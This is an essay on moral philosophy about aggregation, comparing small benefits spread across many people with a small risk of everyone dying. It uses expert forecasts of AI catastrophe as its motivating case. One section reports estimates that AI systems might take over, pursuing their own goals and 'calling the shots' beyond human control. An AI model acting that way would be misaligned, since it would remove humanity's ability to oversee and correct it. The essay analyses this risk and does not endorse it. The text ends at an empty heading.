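# Weighing many small, certain benefits against a small chance of catastrophe

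## What exactly is being weighed?

Many public decisions, such as whether to license a medicine or a power station, weigh a modest benefit for many people against a small chance of serious harm. Governments usually add up the benefits, add up the harms weighted by their probability, and compare the totals. This method is harder to defend when the possible harm is the death of everyone. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether small benefits to different people can together outweigh a life, and about whether people who do not yet exist should count. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this disagreement practical, because it may lengthen billions of lives and, according to some of the people who build it, may kill everyone.

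### A week for everyone

Suppose a policy is certain to give each of the 8 billion people now alive one more week of healthy life, but also adds a 1-in-10,000 chance that everyone dies at once.

The benefit comes to 56 billion days, or about 153 million years of life. To put the risk in the same unit, suppose people have 40 years left on average, or roughly 14,600 days. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 14,600 days is an expected loss of about 1.5 days per person. Each person therefore has an expected net gain of about 5.5 days.

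This calculation finds the *expected value* by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For deaths, a 1 in 10,000 chance of 8 billion deaths gives 800,000 expected deaths. That figure is an average, since under this policy either nobody dies or 8 billion people do. At 40 years each, 800,000 deaths amount to 32 million lost years, about a fifth of the years the policy adds.

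The gain and the loss break even at a risk of about 1 in 2,090, which is 7 days divided by 40 years. Beyond that point the loss grows quickly, while the week stays a week:

| Added risk that everyone dies | Expected deaths | Expected loss per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 2,090 | 3.8 million | 7 days |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | about 5 months |
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 4 years |

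A critic may reject the assumptions behind these sums, which are that a day is worth the same whoever lives it and whenever it comes, and that an extra week is worth as much as any week in the 40 years that a person might lose. The sums also leave out everyone who has not been born. The result depends little on the average of 40 years. A newborn with 80 years ahead loses about 3 days in expectation and still gains on balance, as would anyone with less than about 190 years to live.

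### Where moral theories disagree

The gains are small and spread over billions of people, whereas the loss to each person, if it comes, is total. Philosophers often describe such conflicts in terms of *claims*, the moral reasons each person has for or against an option (a claim against an option is also called a complaint). The more a person stands to gain or lose, the stronger the claim. Each person's claim in favor of the policy is worth one week. Adding these claims together gives an enormous total, but someone who thinks we should compare only the strongest individual claim on each side would weigh one week against perhaps 40 years.

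The word "perhaps" leaves room for a second disagreement, about when to measure a claim. Judging a policy *ex ante* means looking at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Each person then has a certain gain of a week and a tiny chance of early death, which together are worth about 5.5 days, so nobody has a complaint. Judging it *ex post* means looking at how people will fare in each possible outcome. In one of those outcomes, 8 billion people have each lost 40 years for the sake of a week. An ex post theorist may still give that outcome little weight because it is improbable, but cannot remove a person's complaint by averaging their loss with how well they would have fared in other outcomes.

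On some theories, it also matters that everyone would die together. A second policy could give everyone the same week but expose each person to an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Each person's prospects and the expected number of deaths would be the same as under the first policy. But the second policy would almost certainly kill 800,000 people, give or take a few thousand, while the first would very probably kill no one. Theories based only on individual prospects must rank the two policies equally. Most people feel that the policies differ, though not everyone agrees on which is worse.

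The shared catastrophe is distinctive partly because extinction would leave nobody to have children, depriving people not yet born of their chance to exist. On the *total view*, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, so the loss includes all the good lives that would have followed, and there could be a vast number of them. On a strict *person-affecting view*, only people who already exist count, so the loss is limited to 8 billion lives.

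### How the AI case differs

AI's benefits may be far larger than an extra week of life, but they are not certain to arrive. Some of the most useful evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in June and July 2026, the median expert forecast a life expectancy in the United States in 2100 of 95 years if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 85 if it is slow. The experts also expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with rapid progress, and 1.65 million with slow progress.

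Ten years is about 500 times as long as a week. But the forecast is for one rich country at the end of the century, when most of today's adults will be dead, so it does not mean ten more years for each person now living. The gains would also be uneven, whereas the example spreads them evenly. The panel expected rapid progress to more than double the recent rate of economic growth in rich countries but to do much less for poorer ones, and it expected life satisfaction to stay nearly flat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts in an earlier wave predicted that AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years would be positive, which is far from certainty.

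The choice also differs. A government can accept or refuse the policy in the example, whereas the open question about AI is mostly how fast to build it and with what precautions. Going slower may reduce the danger, but more people would die before the benefits reach them.

### How large is the risk?

AI differs most from the example in the probability of catastrophe. Few experts who have published estimates put it as low as 1 in 10,000, and several put it a thousand times higher.

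In May and June 2026, the panel considered the downside, estimating the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The corresponding figures for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. Both optimists and pessimists argued that fast progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

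These forecasts fit the running example better than most, because the example's 1 in 10,000 is an *added* risk. A decision should be judged by the difference it makes, and here the slow and rapid worlds differ by 8 percentage points by 2100. Those 8 points include disasters short of extinction. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would meet the definition and leave more than 7 billion survivors. Worlds with fast and slow progress may also differ in ways unrelated to anyone's choice of speed.

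Paul Christiano gives much higher and more immediate estimates. He helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, formerly led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, he said that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one who tried to stop the US military. A week later, speaking as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he described the danger over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and as significantly more than 10% if developers proceed at full speed without precautions that slow them down. He also saw about a one-in-three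 chance that the present course would lead within a year to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

Christiano's 10% is a probability of takeover, which he does not equate with extinction. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after it, and he regards the outcome as terrible even if they do not. His figure belongs in the last row of the table above only if we assume that a takeover would kill everyone. Other insiders directly estimate the chance that AI kills people. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported one such estimate in September, from a senior researcher at the company.

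In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. He accepts that AI has made extraordinary advances in mathematics, but doubts that this will lead to a system that keeps improving itself without human direction. He argues that present systems get better at objectives that people set for them, and that no one has explained how self-improvement would generate new conceptual frameworks at an ever faster rate. This is an argument against one route to catastrophe, the runaway "intelligence explosion". It has less force against routes that need only careless people using very capable systems.

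The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest official assessment, gives no probability for "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The report was published in February with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries. It says that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how bad it could be. It attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human intentions, and where people will deploy them. It also judged that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of this kind. Christiano, writing nine months and several generations of models later, plainly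 does not hold that view about the year ahead.

### What the estimates can support

For years the standard citation was a 2023 survey in which Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with those of an audience at Harvard University, whose mean was 50.5%. People who choose to attend an event on the subject are likely to be worried about it already, so the comparison mainly shows how much the estimates depend on who answers.

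The wording of the 2023 question made only a limited difference. The organisers assigned researchers at random to three variants, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 5% or 10% for each. But the three variants asked about similar events, whereas the events in different surveys differ in severity by orders of magnitude. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts a million deaths, or 100 billion dollars in losses, as "catastrophic", while extinction would mean 8,000 times as many deaths. This lower threshold makes its findings less alarming than they sound beside the estimates above: 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years.

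There is no record of past extinctions to check forecasters against, and debate does not reliably bring their estimates closer together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* paired a group of worried experts, who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, with a group of sceptics, most of them superforecasters, who put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much after long structured discussion. The participants expected the best short-term test they could devise to close about one percentage point of the gap. Estimates from prominent individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that these individuals do not all mean the same thing by "doom".

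Averaging these numbers would suggest more precision than they have, and they can't settle a close decision that depends on whether the risk is 4% or 6%, but they do allow rough comparisons. LeCun's ceiling of 0.01% equals the 1 in 10,000 of the running example, so a person who shares his view can apply the example to AI almost unchanged. Hardly anyone else can, because even the sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 830. If that were the added chance of everyone's death, each living person would lose about 17 days in expectation, more than twice the week that the policy offers. Anyone who defends building AI quickly therefore has to point to benefits much larger than a week, or argue that haste adds only a small part of the total risk.

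## Can many small benefits outweigh one death?

Suppose that giving everyone an extra week of life would certainly kill one person, who would otherwise have lived another 40 years, instead of exposing everyone to a small risk. The weeks gained would add up to far more time than the years lost, and would still add up to more if a million such people died. Philosophers call adding up different people's benefits and harms *aggregation*, and many of them think we should not do it in a case like this.

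### The transmitter room

The best-known case against adding up benefits comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which Bertram quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station would have to switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that many people are watching and that has an hour left. If the station waits until the match ends, his injury will not get worse, but he will be in agony for another hour.

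A utilitarian, who thinks we should produce the greatest total well-being, has to ask how many people are watching. If Jones's hour of shocks is as bad as ten million people each missing fifteen minutes of football, the station should free him when the audience is five million but not when it is a hundred million. Scanlon thought the station should free him at once, however large the audience. His theory, contractualism, says we must be able to justify our actions to each person separately. No viewer could reasonably ask Jones to endure an hour of shocks so that they can see the whole match. The viewers can't make a stronger demand by combining their complaints, because no one suffers the combined loss.

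Bertram doubts that the case works as an appeal to common moral conviction, and some football supporters would surely let Jones wait. But Jones will survive, and far fewer people would keep the match on if he were going to die.

### Why numbers might not count

Adding up benefits and harms within a single life is ordinary prudence. A person who puts up with an hour at the dentist to avoid weeks of toothache gets the benefit as well as the discomfort. When the harm falls on one person and the benefit on others, the benefit does not compensate the person harmed. Philosophers call this the *separateness of persons*. Thomas Nagel drew from it a method of comparing each person's claim, alone, with each competing claim, alone. This method always favors the person with the most at stake, no matter how many others each have a little at stake. Nagel thought that a plausible morality would combine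 this method with adding up benefits and harms across people.

John Taurek opposed combining different people's benefits. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977), he imagined having enough of a drug to save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. If all six were strangers, Taurek would flip a coin, and he would still flip it if the choice were between David and fifty people.

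Taurek began by supposing that David owns the drug. David may surely keep it, and if someone tells him that five deaths are worse than one, he can ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose a life, as David would, but nobody would lose five lives. If David may save himself, then a friend who owns the drug may save David. But an owner who cares equally about all six should give each an equal chance. We rescue five paintings from a fire instead of one because their value to us adds up, but for Taurek a person's death matters because of what that person loses, and the loss is no greater when others die too. "Suffering is not additive in this way," he wrote, just as many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

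Taurek thought that someone may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, and inferred that a third party may also save the arm. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) identified the premise this argument mainly depends on, that a bystander may do whatever the person at risk may do. But the third party would not be giving up an arm. Morality may allow people to favor themselves without allowing an impartial rescuer to do the same on their behalf.

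Taurek also made a large concession about a case in which a volcano threatens many people at the north end of an island and a handful in the south. The captain of the only coastguard ship must choose where to go first, and Taurek accepted that the captain may have a duty to sail north. The islanders own the ship together, and if none of them knew in advance where they would be, they could all have agreed to a policy of saving the most people, because it gave each of them the best chance. This argument justifies saving the larger number by appealing to each person's ex ante prospects, without claiming that more deaths are worse. It also applies to much of what governments do with public money, but not to a case in which the southerners always knew that they would be outnumbered.

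### Counting only relevant claims

Few philosophers would flip the coin, but many agree with Taurek about headaches. *Limited aggregation* is an attempt to keep both convictions. Scanlon defended a version of it, and Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, worked one out in detail. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give a claim to everyone whose well-being is at stake.
2. Treat claims as competing if it is impossible to satisfy them together.
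3. Measure a claim's strength by how much the person would gain and how badly off they would otherwise be.
4. Discard any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. Add up the claims that remain, weighted by strength, and choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum.

The argument depends on the fourth step, and *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) offers a test for it. A weaker claim is relevant if, imagining yourself in the place of the person who has it and caring about yourself as much as morality permits, you could put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. A person about to become paraplegic may spend their own resources on preventing it, even if the same resources would save a dying stranger, so their claim is relevant. A claim to be spared a mild headache is not relevant, because no one may let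 a stranger die to avoid one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a young adult's death has a strength of 1,000, a case of paraplegia 400 and a day's mild headache 0.01. If a health service can prevent either one death or three cases of paraplegia, it should prevent the paraplegia, because 1,200 is more than 1,000. If it can prevent either one death or a billion headaches, the headaches have the larger total, 10 million to 1,000. But the headaches fail the test, so the service should prevent the death. If it can choose any one of the three options, the headaches are again excluded and it should prevent the paraplegia.

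Voorhoeve reports an online survey that asked 532 people whether any number of cases of paraplegia, or of headaches, could take priority over one death:

| Enough paraplegia? | Enough headaches? | Theories that agree | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Utilitarianism, prioritarianism | 4.1% |
| Yes | No | Limited aggregation | 63.9% |
| No | No | Maximin | 31.2% |

*Prioritarianism* is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It raises the number of headaches needed to outweigh a death, but enough headaches still would. *Maximin* is the rule of always doing the most for the worst off. Most respondents were philosophy students in London or subscribers to a European philosophy mailing list, so the survey is poor evidence of what the public thinks. It does show that the pattern appeals to more people than the few who defend it in print.

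Real policy provides some evidence too. In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for poor Americans, by cost-effectiveness. They recommended putting tooth capping ahead of treatment for terminal appendicitis, which outraged the public. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that health systems routinely treat minor ailments and hardly anyone protests. Voorhoeve replies that some minor ailments become serious, and that citizens may pay more for a system that also treats small complaints, in which case treating those complaints takes nothing from the dying. In Oregon the budget was unlikely to grow, so funding tooth capping would have left less money for treating appendicitis.

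By Voorhoeve's test, an extra week of life counts against a death only if a person may choose the week for themselves when they could instead give a stranger 40 years. It is hard to believe that this is permissible, so a limited aggregationist would refuse to accept even one certain death in exchange for an extra week each for 8 billion people, or even 8 trillion.

### From one death to a week in eleven steps

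The most famous argument against stopping there is the *spectrum argument*. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) starts with one death and says that enough severe mutilations would be worse. Enough cases of a slightly smaller harm would be worse than those mutilations, and so on down through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If every step is right, some number of headaches is worse than a death.

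The argument works just as well with lengths of life. It would be worse for five people to lose 20 years each than for one person to lose 40, and worse again for 25 people to lose ten years each. If we keep halving the loss and multiplying the number of people by five, then after eleven steps in all, about 49 million people each lose a week. The running example has over 160 times as many people. So anyone who accepts all eleven steps seems bound to accept that the week for everyone outweighs the death.

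One response is to reject a step in the argument and hold that some harm is so bad that a single case is worse than any number of cases of the next harm down. *Headaches, Lives and Value* defends a view of this kind, on which no number of headaches can outweigh the loss of a good life. Norcross finds such a break most tempting at death, but doubts that anyone can seriously believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. A break looks even stranger when only lengths of life are at stake. We would have to say, for example, that it is worse for one person to lose four weeks of life than for everyone else to lose two.

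The general form of the argument has a gap. Even if enough slightly smaller harms can always outweigh a given harm, a finite number of steps may not lead from a headache to a death, just as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ... never reaches 1. This gap doesn't affect a chain that someone has written out, such as the eleven steps above.

Another way out is to deny that "worse than" is *transitive*. "Taller than" is transitive, because anyone taller than Ann must also be taller than everyone Ann is taller than. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue against transitivity with a series of very long lives. The first contains two years of torture, and each later life contains a slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long, until the last contains 32 million years of a mild hangnail. Each life seems worse than the one before, yet the last seems better than the first. Norcross replies that nobody has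 reliable intuitions about such lives. Two years out of 32 million is the same proportion as 2.6 minutes out of 80 years.

He also describes the problem a person would face without transitivity. The driver of a runaway trolley can send it down one of three tracks, causing one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches. If the legs are worse than the death, the headaches worse than the legs and the death worse than the headaches, then whichever track the driver chooses, another would have been better.

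Limited aggregationists can likewise accept every step in the chain, since each loss is relevant to the next, while denying that a week is relevant to a death. But then the right choice between two groups can depend on an option that nobody will take. Suppose that preventing a thousand cases of paraplegia matters more than preventing one death, that saving a billion people from losing a finger matters more than preventing the paraplegia, and that a lost finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. If the only choice is between the paraplegia and the fingers, a limited aggregationist saves the fingers. If it is also possible to save the dying person, the fingers no longer count, because they are not relevant to a death, and the people facing paraplegia come first. An official would therefore have to find out whether the dying person could be saved, even knowing that nobody would save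 him.

Voorhoeve answers with a case in which you have a spare room. You may decline to take in an asylum seeker for several months, because that is a large sacrifice. Then an old friend, whom you once promised a long stay, asks to come. You may not break the promise merely to keep your privacy, but you may break it to take in the asylum seeker. So the friend's request makes it wrong to go on living alone, even though you will not take the friend in. The case shows that an option can matter without being chosen. The analogy is weaker on the point critics challenge most, because it is not obvious why respect for a dying person should require us to save somebody else's legs. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve's attempts to deal with these circular patterns of choice fail.

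### Merging the wards

Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) raises a different problem that arises when each group contains harms of several sizes. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, retells it with a hospital that can send help to only one of two wards. Assume that four lost limbs are as bad as one death, and four lost fingers as bad as one case of paraplegia. A lost limb is relevant to a death, but a lost finger is not.

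A hospital can help only one of two wards. One contains a dying man, and the other a thousand people who will each lose a finger. The hospital should help the dying man. Then a hundred patients facing paraplegia join his ward, and five patients who will each lose a limb join the other. This makes the case for helping his ward much stronger. Yet some versions of limited aggregation imply that the hospital should switch to the other ward, because the five limbs outweigh the death and the thousand fingers can then outweigh the hundred cases of paraplegia. Horton and Hart agree that this implication is absurd.

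A limited aggregationist can avoid the absurdity by continuing to save the dying man's ward. But if the hospital had met the same patients in two separate choices, it should have saved the five limbs over the dying man, and the thousand fingers over the hundred cases of paraplegia. When the limbs and fingers share one ward and the dying man and the paraplegia cases share the other, the limited aggregationist would therefore save the two groups that should have lost the separate choices. Horton takes these two results to be the only possibilities, and concludes that we should always add up benefits.

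Hart replies that the possibilities are not alternatives, because a careful theory can avoid the absurd switch but no form of limited aggregation can avoid the reversal. If the same groups are paired differently, the dying man takes priority over the thousand fingers, and the paraplegia takes priority over the five limbs. The two groups that were passed over in the first pairing now take priority in both cases. Whatever the hospital does with the merged wards, it will contradict one of these pairs of results.

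But Hart does not think the reversal is damaging. The value of a combination often differs from the sum of its parts, as when a football team of better players loses to one that plays well together. To explain the reversal, he proposes a rule called *Match by Closeness*, which sets each claim against the relevant claims nearest to it in strength. When the wards merge, the limbs are closer to paraplegia than to death, so a few of the paraplegia cases cancel them. The fingers are irrelevant to the death, so nothing is left to outweigh it. Hart thinks this also treats patients with more respect, because it is better to tell someone that she lost out to people with a similar injury than to people with a far smaller one.

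Horton had tried to make the reversal look ridiculous with a case in which you have one pair of buttons on your left and another on your right, and each button saves one group. The reversal would mean that if your arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, you should save the limbs and then the fingers. With slightly longer arms, you could save the dying man and the people facing paraplegia. Hart answers that you make two free choices however long your arms are, but in the merged wards, saving the limbs commits the hospital to saving the fingers too.

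Administrators could change which patients a hospital should help just by moving beds, without changing anyone's injury. Similarly, a government that votes on a package of measures might rightly reach a different verdict from one that votes on each measure separately.

Horton later developed a challenge based on cases that involve risk and several decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the challenge arises even without risk, and traces it to principles about how choices at different times should fit together, which Wu rejects.

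### Three islands in the fog

*A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk 2024) turns the circle of preferences into a conflict between basic rules of choice. In its example, you have a ship carrying medicine. Without the medicine, the only inhabitant of one island will die, a thousand people on another will each lose an arm, and a million people on a third will each lose a finger. A limited aggregationist prefers saving the arms to saving the life, the fingers to the arms, and the life to the fingers.

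In thick fog, you know only that one island is near, another is farther off and the third is out of reach. There are three equally likely positions:

| Nearer island | Farther island | Limited aggregationist's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 1,000 arms | Farther |
| 1,000 arms | 1,000,000 fingers | Farther |
| 1,000,000 fingers | 1 death | Farther |

Since the farther island is the right choice in every position, it seems right to head there without waiting for the fog to lift. But each islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever island you go to. The only difference is that the longer trip makes them wait, which is stressful, so every islander would vote for the nearer island.

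So a limited aggregationist has to reject one of three principles. The first is that an option is right if it would be right however the facts turned out. The second is that we should not choose what is worse in prospect for everyone. The third is that a better prize is preferable to a worse one at the same odds, and Kowalczyk thinks that rejecting this one is much less plausible. That leaves a choice between judging ex post and judging ex ante, which matters much more when everyone faces a small chance of death.

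### The price of always adding up

Someone who adds up everyone's benefits and harms avoids all these puzzles. They can keep transitivity, get the same answer however the hospital arranges its wards, and head for the nearer island. But they also have to leave Jones in the transmitter room if enough people are watching, and let someone die to prevent enough headaches.

Norcross argues that most of us already accept a similar trade-off. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience. Few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Those who do would face the same argument about a limit of 40 miles per hour, then 30, and finally about banning private cars. Killing people is no less wrong when nobody can find out who they were, so it doesn't matter that nobody can name the people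 a lower limit would have saved.

Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, finds the analogy dubious and says that Norcross's main argument also relies on a false assumption. One clear difference between the cases is that most of the people whom fast roads put at risk also drive on them, so each accepts a small danger in return for their own convenience, while Jones gets nothing from the match.

Norcross's suspicion of intuitions about huge numbers is harder to dismiss. Nobody can picture ten billion headaches, and someone who tries will probably just imagine a large crowd. The feeling that no number of headaches could outweigh a death may come from this failure of imagination. A limited aggregationist can answer that no one in the crowd, however large, has a complaint that comes close to the dying person's, and that this objection never depended on picturing the total.

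Aggregationists also argue that the separateness of persons supports their view. *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* argues that their opponents fail to want each person's well-being separately. If someone cares about the second, third and fiftieth person in danger for their own sake, each of those people should strengthen the case for a rescue. This is a good argument against Taurek's coin flip, but a weaker one against limited aggregation, which does count each additional person whose claim is relevant.

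Each position therefore conflicts with something that most people believe. Taurek has to deny that saving fifty people is better than saving one. A defender of maximin has to let any number of people become paraplegic to prevent one death. Limited aggregationists can agree with common opinion about both cases, but must accept that the choice between two groups can depend on what other options are available and how the groups are combined. Full aggregationists avoid that implication, but must accept that enough trivial benefits can justify a death.

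Limited aggregation is harder to defend in government than in a rescue. A project that affects 8 billion people is practically certain to kill at least one of them, through a construction accident or a rare side effect, and most of those who benefit will gain only a little. If one foreseeable death outweighed any number of small benefits, governments could build very little. To avoid this, a limited aggregationist can measure each person's claim by their chance of dying, instead of by the death that someone is almost certain to suffer.

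## What if each person faces only a small chance of death?

Almost everything people do carries some risk of death, and that risk rarely stops them. Someone who would not let one person die to prevent any number of headaches may still drive to the store for aspirin. If enough people make that trip, some of them will die. Aggregationists argue that their opponents therefore already accept the trade they claim to reject.

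### Five million trips to the pharmacy

In *Great Harms from Small Benefits Grow* (1998), Norcross gave a second argument that headaches can outweigh a death. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, sets it out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better for five million people each to run that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for a day.
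3. So it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to have a moderate headache for a day.

To support the first premise, Norcross imagines a deadly gas that will either certainly kill one person or expose five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each. On average, five of the five million would die, and the chance that nobody would die is less than 1%. To support the second, he points out that it is sensible for one person to drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller despite the tiny risk of a fatal crash, so it is also sensible for five million people to do so separately.

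The conclusion follows only if "better than" is transitive, and many philosophers who reject aggregation doubt that any single scale of better and worse settles what we ought to do. The premises are also persuasive under different ways of judging. The gas case is persuasive ex post, when we judge by the outcome and compare five deaths with one. Ex ante, the lone victim faces certain death while each of the five million faces almost no danger, so someone who judges by individual prospects can refuse to sacrifice him. The pharmacy case is persuasive ex ante, because the trip is worth the risk for each driver. Ex post, about five people have died for the sake of relieving headaches, which is what Norcross's opponents object to. Anyone who judges only ex ante or only ex post therefore has grounds to deny one of the premises.

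The gas case also depends on the five million risks being independent. If a single one-in-a-million accident would kill all five million people together, the average would still be five deaths, but the chance that nobody dies would rise from under 1% to 99.9999%. Killing one person for certain to avoid that gamble is much harder to accept.

### A lift to the airport

Dougherty rebuilds the argument without any claim about which outcomes are better. You may drive a friend to the airport to spare her the subway, even though the drive slightly raises her chance of dying. You may serve a guest raw fish, even though cooking it would be a little safer. Yet most people think you may not cure other people's headaches, however many there are, when you could save a life instead. Dougherty argues that these beliefs are inconsistent.

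Suppose a man has swallowed a poison that causes a headache and then death. One antidote is certain to save him but leaves the headache. Another also cures the headache but has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing completely. If the lift to the airport is acceptable, so is the riskier antidote. If you may give it to one patient, you may give it to every patient in a long line, because treating one does not change the risk to the others. But if the line is long enough, about one patient in every billion will almost certainly die, while the rest lose their headaches. If you may make that result almost certain, it is hard to see why you may not bring it about directly, by leaving one person to die and curing 999,999,999 headaches.

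Dougherty thinks you should judge each independent risk on its own, however many you take. Whether to go home on Tuesday to check that the gas is off depends on Tuesday's danger and inconvenience, not on how often you failed to check before. On this view, Parfit was mistaken when he wrote that we should not ignore a very small chance when we will take it a very large number of times, and repetition alone is no reason to stop taking the risk at some point. The answer would be different if each risk made the next one larger, as when every child who boards a small lifeboat makes it more likely to sink.

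An ex ante theorist can also appeal to each person's prospects to explain why you may give everyone in the line the riskier antidote but may not leave one person to die so that others can lose their headaches. The riskier antidote gives every patient in the line better prospects, while the person left to die gets no such benefit. Dougherty replies with a case in which a giant roulette wheel sends vials of antidote down chutes to a billion poisoned people. You can load it with a billion vials that save lives but leave the headaches, or with 999,999,999 vials that also cure them. If relief from a headache is worth a one-in-a-billion chance of death, everyone has better prospects with the smaller batch. But one person is certain to get nothing and die, and Dougherty finds it plainly wrong to choose that batch. He admits that he has no satisfactory way to reconcile these judgements, and if we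 stopped tolerating everyday risks, we would have to give up using lifts, eating raw fish and kissing.

Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, describes the same problem in public policy. A government that plants trees beside highways for their looks can expect one of them to eventually contribute to a fatal crash. Lazar thinks a plausible theory must permit us to begin such a series of small risks, even when it will very probably end in a death. This is difficult for an ex post theorist who treats the whole series as a single choice. The expected death then makes the small benefits irrelevant, and governments could again build very little. The theorist might answer that a series is permissible when each act in it is, even if a single act with the same total risk would be wrong. Lazar finds this answer strained but doesn't rule it out.

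### Dying together or separately

The risk in the running example can be shared, so that either everyone dies or nobody does, or independent for each person, so that about 800,000 people will almost certainly die. Ex ante, each person's prospects are the same in both versions, and nobody has a complaint against either.

To judge the policy ex post, we have to state the complaint of a victim whom nobody can yet identify. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) describes a method, suggested by Bastian Steuwer, that lists whoever ends up worst off under the policy first, then whoever ends up second worst off, and so on. We assign a complaint to each position on the list and reduce it in proportion to the chance that the harm will not occur.

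With a shared risk, every place on the list has the same 1-in-10,000 chance of belonging to someone who dies, so each complaint of 40 lost years shrinks to about 1.5 days. With independent risks, the people in nearly all of the first 800,000 places are practically certain to die, so their complaints hardly shrink.

| | Shared risk | Independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 800,000 | 800,000 |
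| Chance that nobody dies | 99.99% | Practically zero |
| Each person's expected net gain | 5.5 days | 5.5 days |
| Strongest ex post complaint, after discounting | About 1.5 days | About 40 years |

An ex post theorist who discounts in this way will accept the gamble with everyone's life, because a week is worth more than 1.5 days. But they will reject the independent version, because someone will almost certainly die and no individual's gain of a week is large enough to weigh against that death.

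The two verdicts allow very different expected death tolls. If the theorist compares only the strongest complaint on each side, a shared risk is acceptable up to about 1 in 2,090, where the expected toll is 3.8 million deaths. Independent risks become unacceptable once the chance that *anyone* dies passes 1 in 2,090. Among 8 billion people, that happens when each person's risk reaches about 1 in 17 trillion, with an expected toll of about one two-thousandth of a death.

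Curran defends treating the two kinds of risk differently. In her view, the expected number of deaths matters morally only as a guide to what is likely to happen, and so to what we can say in our defense. Someone who imposes the shared risk can truthfully say that almost certainly nobody will die. Many people would find that reassuring, and a mild preference for the shared risk would not be absurd. But it is hard to believe that this defense justifies accepting several million expected deaths in one case and refusing a tiny fraction of a death in the other.

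The reason for the gap is also troubling. A person killed in the independent version loses the same thing they would lose in the shared one. Their place on the list carries a stronger complaint only because, if they had been lucky, somebody else would have died instead. Johann Frick has asked why that should matter to the victim. People who reject aggregation usually do so because they think we should compare individuals one at a time, but here the strength of one person's complaint depends on what is likely to happen to the others. I think this is a serious reason to distrust the discounted ex post view as a guide to catastrophic risk.

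An ex post theorist could avoid the result by deciding which claims are relevant before discounting any. A possible death, however unlikely, would then make the weeks irrelevant, and the theorist would reject both versions. Curran thinks this rules out too much. A new flight path might shorten many journeys but pass over an island with a single inhabitant, who would face a tiny risk of a plane falling on him. On this approach, no amount of convenience could justify the route.

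### Ten patients or a hundred million citizens

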